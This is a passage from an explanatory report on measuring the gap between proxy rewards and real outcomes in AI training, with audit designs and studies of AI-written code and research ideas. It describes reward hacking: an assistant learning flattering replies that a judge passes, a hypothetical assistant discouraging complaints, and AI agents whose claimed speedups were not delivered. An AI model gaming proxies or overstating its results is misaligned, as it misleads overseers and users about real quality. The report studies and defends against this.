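One plausible explanation is that the two studies used the labels differently. In CARE, a bought answer immediately replaces the reward for that problem, so choosing a badly mislabelled problem removes a known harm. Ye and Benton's test used a few examples to teach a proxy how to grade everything else. Two prompts made from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average, which could easily hide a small benefit from selection.

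The type of task may also matter. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but the expert's score for a single story varied by 4 to 5 points when it graded the story again. The largest disagreements between proxy and expert will therefore include some cases where the expert's score was unusually high or low, and training the proxy on those cases would teach it noise.

Duan and colleagues' results show that selection can help when the labels train a grader, but their tests used mathematics and many thousands of labels, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Ye and Benton did not test selection with their fine-tuned proxies, and doing so on stories would help. A gain would suggest that ten examples in a prompt were too few for selection to matter, and no gain would make the subjective task the more likely explanation.

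Until someone runs that test, random selection is a sensible default for feedback on subjective work, and it keeps the bias correction simple. A developer who trains on pseudo-labels for problems with definite answers should first drop the doubtful pseudo-labels, then spend the budget on problems where the policy's most common answer is probably wrong but some of its other answers may be right.

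## Measuring the gap between proxy and outcome

However a developer chooses and combines labels, training can raise the proxy more than it raises the outcome. Write P₀ and P₁ for the average proxy result before and after training, and Y₀ and Y₁ for the average outcome. The proxy-outcome gap is

(P₁ − P₀) − (Y₁ − Y₀),

the improvement that the proxy reports minus the improvement in the outcome. In the earlier example where warm goodbyes spread from half of the assistant's replies to 90%, the judge's pass rate rose from 80% to 88%, while the share of repairs that lasted stayed at 68%. The gap is therefore 8 points. The judge was already 12 points too generous before training, but a constant error doesn't make the new version look better than the old one, so it adds nothing to the gap.

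The two improvements must be in the same units. Pass rates and success rates are both percentages, but a reward model's score has no natural unit, so the company can use old sessions to convert each score to a success rate. If old replies that scored as highly as the new version's succeeded 76% of the time, and only 68% of the new replies succeed, the gap is again 8 points.

### Why agreement on old outputs is not enough

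Developers often check a proxy by counting how often it agrees with the outcome on past outputs. Suppose the judge agrees with the outcome for 95% of plain replies but passes every flattering reply, although only 30% of those lead to a lasting repair. If 1% of past replies flatter the customer, the judge agrees with the outcome in 94% of past sessions. In the best-of-n example, choosing the best of 100 drafts produced a flattering reply 60% of the time. At that rate, the judge would agree with the outcome in only 56% of sessions, even though it treats each kind of reply the same way as before.

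A larger test on old sessions would give a more precise figure, but for the wrong mix of replies. The company could examine flattering replies separately, but it would first have to suspect flattery, and 1,000 old sessions contain only about ten such replies. Even the advantage correlation usually failed to reveal the decline in Ye and Benton's runs. The company therefore needs outcomes for replies that the new version writes.

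### Designing an audit

A randomised comparison of the old and new versions provides those outcomes.

1. Before looking at any results, the company writes down the outcome, the number of customers and the end date. The outcome might be that the printer works after 30 days with the customer's settings intact. The company also decides how to count people who don't answer the phone.
2. It assigns each new customer at random to the old or the new version during the same weeks. If it compared this month's customers with last month's, a new printer model could change the success rate.
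3. It chooses whom to follow up at random, whatever the judge's score. If staff phoned only the customers whose sessions the judge failed, they would never find the bad repairs that the judge passed.
4. It waits 30 days. Staff who don't know which version a customer had then record the outcome.
5. It calculates both improvements and the gap, with a confidence interval.

Evidence from software supports hiding the version from the people who record the outcome. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey about code changes that had passed automatic tests. In it, 85.4% of respondents said they would readily accept a documentation update from a person without asking for more explanation, but only 66.9% said they would accept one from an AI system. These are stated intentions, but a similar prejudice among the company's staff could create or hide a difference between versions.

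To detect a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

customers with known outcomes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 70% to 65%, n is about 1,370 in each group, or 2,740 in all. A fall to 60% requires only about 350 in each group, but a fall to 67.5% requires about 5,400. With 200 customers in each group, the company would detect the fall to 65% only 19% of the time, so finding no significant difference would be little reassurance.

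If half of the customers don't answer the follow-up call, the company has to enrol twice as many. The results may still be biased if one version's dissatisfied customers are less likely to answer. A prediction-powered estimate can reduce the number of outcomes the company needs. If the judge's verdicts correlate with the outcome at 0.60 in both groups, about 880 outcomes per group could be enough, provided the company measures the judge's error separately for each version.

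### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured this gap for research ideas. The proxy was experts' ratings of written proposals, and the outcome was experts' ratings of the finished projects. Some ideas came from human researchers and others from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 43 researchers carried out one idea, drawn at random from topics they had chosen. The work took an average of 103 hours per project. Reviewers then rated the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

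In the definition above, human ideas are the old policy and AI ideas are the new one. The table shows the average rating of AI ideas minus the average rating of human ideas, with ratings given on scales from 1 to 10.

| Rating | AI advantage, proposals | AI advantage, finished projects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.87 | −0.17 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | +1.25 | −0.59 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | +1.17 | −0.66 | 1.83 |
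| Overall | +0.79 | −0.56 | 1.35 |

All four gaps are statistically significant. The AI ideas also received lower ratings than the human ideas after execution, but that difference is not significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore gives good evidence that proposal ratings exaggerated the advantage of AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

Reviewers of the proposals often had to assume that the experiments would work. Those who saw the finished projects could also notice poor results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one, but leaving these projects out did not change the conclusion. Dropouts are also unlikely to explain the gap, because 23 of the 66 researchers who started did not finish, and only one of those 23 stopped because of the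 idea.

Proposal ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas from the same source would be rated higher after execution. The correlation between overall ratings before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, though both figures are rough because the samples were small. A developer who used proposal ratings to choose the best AI ideas might have done almost no better than choosing at random.

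The study covered only ideas about prompting language models, and the final rating was still an opinion, based on a short paper and its code. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments and using the predictions to rank ideas or as a reward. The gap appeared even though nobody in this study had trained the idea generator on reviewers' ratings. Training it on a predictor that misses the same problems as the reviewers would probably widen the gap.

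### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Tests are a cheap proxy for that decision. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

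Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, all four would fail 6% of the time, so finding no mergeable changes is weaker evidence than it seems. The reasons for failure are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on such tasks. The tests measured useful progress but did not cover all the work needed to make a change mergeable.

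In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the AI merge rates by 0.68. The merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These differences imply an average test pass rate of roughly 58% and an average merge rate of roughly 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

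Dividing by 0.68 is right if maintainers sometimes reject good code by chance but never accept bad code that way. If they sometimes accept bad code, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the true difference is larger. However, the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the difference as a limit on what the models can do.

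The 24-point difference, like the judge's 12-point overestimate, is a difference in level, while the gap defined above depends on how fast each measure improves. Across five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the test pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate (95% interval about −1 to 20). Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year (about 6 to 25), so the choice of units determines whether the gap is statistically significant. The gap also shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide interval, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. These results suggest that the tests overstated progress but don't establish it. They also can't show how much of any gap came from training on tests, because the models came from two companies and differed in many ways.

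Merging is in turn a proxy for whether the code does its job. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 pull requests that maintainers had merged and in which AI agents claimed to make software faster. Eighteen met the study's criterion for delivering the claimed gain, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and includes only pull requests that also modified the tests, so the failure rate among all merged changes could be quite different.

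Public merge records are especially weak evidence. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests receive no review. The decision to merge also depends on reputation. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose with an agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%. Training on public merge records would therefore partly reward the policy for working on projects that already trusted it.

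### Outcomes for the action not taken

Each customer receives one reply, so nobody sees what another reply would have achieved. Random assignment solves this problem for averages, because each group's outcomes estimate what would have happened on average to the other group. Ordinary records don't allow this comparison. Guerdan and colleagues describe selective labels, where a decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. For example, courts can observe new arrests only among defendants they release on bail.

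Suppose the old assistant handles 500 easy faults, fixes 80% of them, and passes harder ones to technicians. A new version does just as well on the easy faults but also handles 300 of the harder ones and fixes half, so its overall success rate is 69%. Whether customers gain depends on how many of those 300 the technicians would have fixed. If they would have fixed 70%, the change results in 60 fewer lasting repairs, and if 40%, it results in 30 more. The company can't tell which from the new version's records, because no technician saw those customers. It could find out by sending a random share of the harder cases to technicians.

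The recorded outcome may also be wrong, and the action taken can change how often it is wrong. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues show this in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) for the health-care algorithm that used spending as a proxy for medical need. They calculated how often spending wrongly indicated need (the false positive rate, α) and how often it missed real need (the false negative rate, β).

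| Patients | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 38% |
| Not enrolled in the care programme | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

A likely reason is that enrolled patients receive closer supervision, which costs money whatever their health. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to the people who received each action gives a true rate of

The formula (observed − α) / (1 − α − β) estimates the outcome's true rate from the proxy's observed rate, where α is the proxy's false positive rate and β is its false negative rate. Both error rates should come from the same group as the observed rate. For example, if half of the enrolled patients had high need, 75.5% of all enrolled patients would have high costs. Applying the formula to that 75.5% with the enrolled patients' error rates gives the correct 50%, but using the error rates for all patients gives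 154%, which is impossible.

Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into the loss used to train a predictor. They also give more weight to people who were unlikely to receive the action they got, so that each action's weighted group resembles the whole population. When all the assumptions hold, training on proxy labels has the same expected loss as training on the true outcomes.

The correction requires the error rates, which can't be estimated from proxy labels alone. The paper's method of estimating them assumes, for example, that some kind of patient never has the outcome. Any positive labels for these patients must be errors, so the fraction of them labeled positive is the false positive rate. If no such patients exist, the estimate is wrong. The basic method also assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone who receives the same action. This is probably false when spending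 is the proxy, because Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. The researchers say their method can be combined with others that let the rates vary.

Like the surrogate index, the method assumes that treatment is random among people with the same recorded characteristics. If doctors enrolled patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, reweighting would not remove the bias. A randomised audit avoids this problem but doesn't reveal the error rates, so the company would still have to check some reported outcomes more carefully, for instance by sending a technician to test the printer.

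### Whether to train on a good measure

Some AI alignment researchers argue that a developer with a measure that follows the target well should keep it for testing instead of training on it. A model trained on a test will probably pass it whether or not the model is good, so the developer can no longer use the test to reject bad models. The opposing argument is that training on a good measure also makes good models more common, which may matter more than losing the test.

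Bayes' rule shows that either side can be right. Let G mean that a new version is good and T that it passes the test. Then

odds(G given T) = [P(T given G) / P(T given not G)] × odds(G).

Training on the measure usually lowers the ratio in brackets and raises the odds of G. The table uses invented numbers for a developer who discards every version that fails.

| | Held back | Trained on, large benefit | Trained on, small benefit |
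|---|---|---|---|
| Versions that are good | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Good versions that pass | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Bad versions that pass | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Passing versions that are good | 43% | 54% | 28% |
| Training runs for each pass | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Training on the measure makes the test nearly useless, whether the benefit of training is large or small. If the benefit is large, a version that passes is still more likely to be good than one that passes under the policy of holding the measure back. If the benefit is small, a passing version is much less likely to be good, and the high pass rate hides the difference.

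Cost also affects the choice, since a developer who can afford only one training run can't keep discarding failures. The figure of 2.4 runs holds only if the runs are independent. Successive runs share most of their data and methods, so a failure is evidence that the next run will fail too. The developer may learn more by using the measure to compare training methods in small trial runs and dropping those that do badly, instead of repeating one method until a version passes. Timing could also matter, because a weak model early in training may be able to pass a test only by behaving well, while a stronger one may find a way around it.

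Nobody knows these probabilities in advance for a real system. A developer could estimate them by training several small models each way and testing them all on another trustworthy measure that none of them trained on. Without such evidence, keeping at least one good measure out of training is the safer default, because a developer who trains on every measure can't find out whether doing so was a mistake.

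Testing on held-out cases can miss a gap between proxy and outcome if the test uses the same proxy as training. Suppose the company trains the assistant on whether customers report a fault within 30 days, and keeps 1,000 customers out of training. The rate of fault reports among those customers can show whether the assistant's gains extend to new people, but not whether it has learned to discourage complaints, because a customer who stays silent still counts as a success. A technician could detect this by inspecting a random sample of printers, as long as the company doesn't train on the inspections.

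### How an audit set becomes another proxy

A developer can over-optimise against an audit without training on it, by using the audit to choose among many versions. Suppose the company makes 20 new versions, all with the same 70% success rate as the old one, and follows 200 customers for each. By chance alone, the best will appear to have a success rate of about 76%. With 1,370 customers for each version, the figure will still be about 72%. If the company compares each version with its own control group, there is also a 40% chance that at least one will seem significantly better than the old version.

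Testing the winner on new customers removes this bias, but not systematic errors in the audit's outcome. Choosing among many versions favours those that benefit from such errors, just as choosing among many drafts favoured flattery. If the audit counts silence as success, the company could select the version that best discourages complaints, and the results from new customers would seem to confirm the choice.

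Fixed test sets become less useful faster, because developers reuse the same cases and models may see them in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode, a newer set from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure whether maintainers would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the set grades each change with hidden tests and a marking scheme that a maintainer wrote. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says each of the 150 tasks took 40 hours of work. It also claims 81% fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro, though this is the vendor's own figure.

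A set of 150 tasks with marking schemes turns maintainers' judgement into a proxy score that developers can reuse cheaply. If developers use this score to choose training data and methods, they will gradually select models that suit those tasks and marking schemes. Someone then has to ask maintainers to judge new changes to check whether the score still matches their decisions.

The company can use a reusable test set for everyday choices and keep a separate group of customers for deciding whether to release. It should record how many versions it has compared on each, and look at the release group's results only once it has settled on a version. If that version fails, the company needs new customers and another 30 days to test its replacement.
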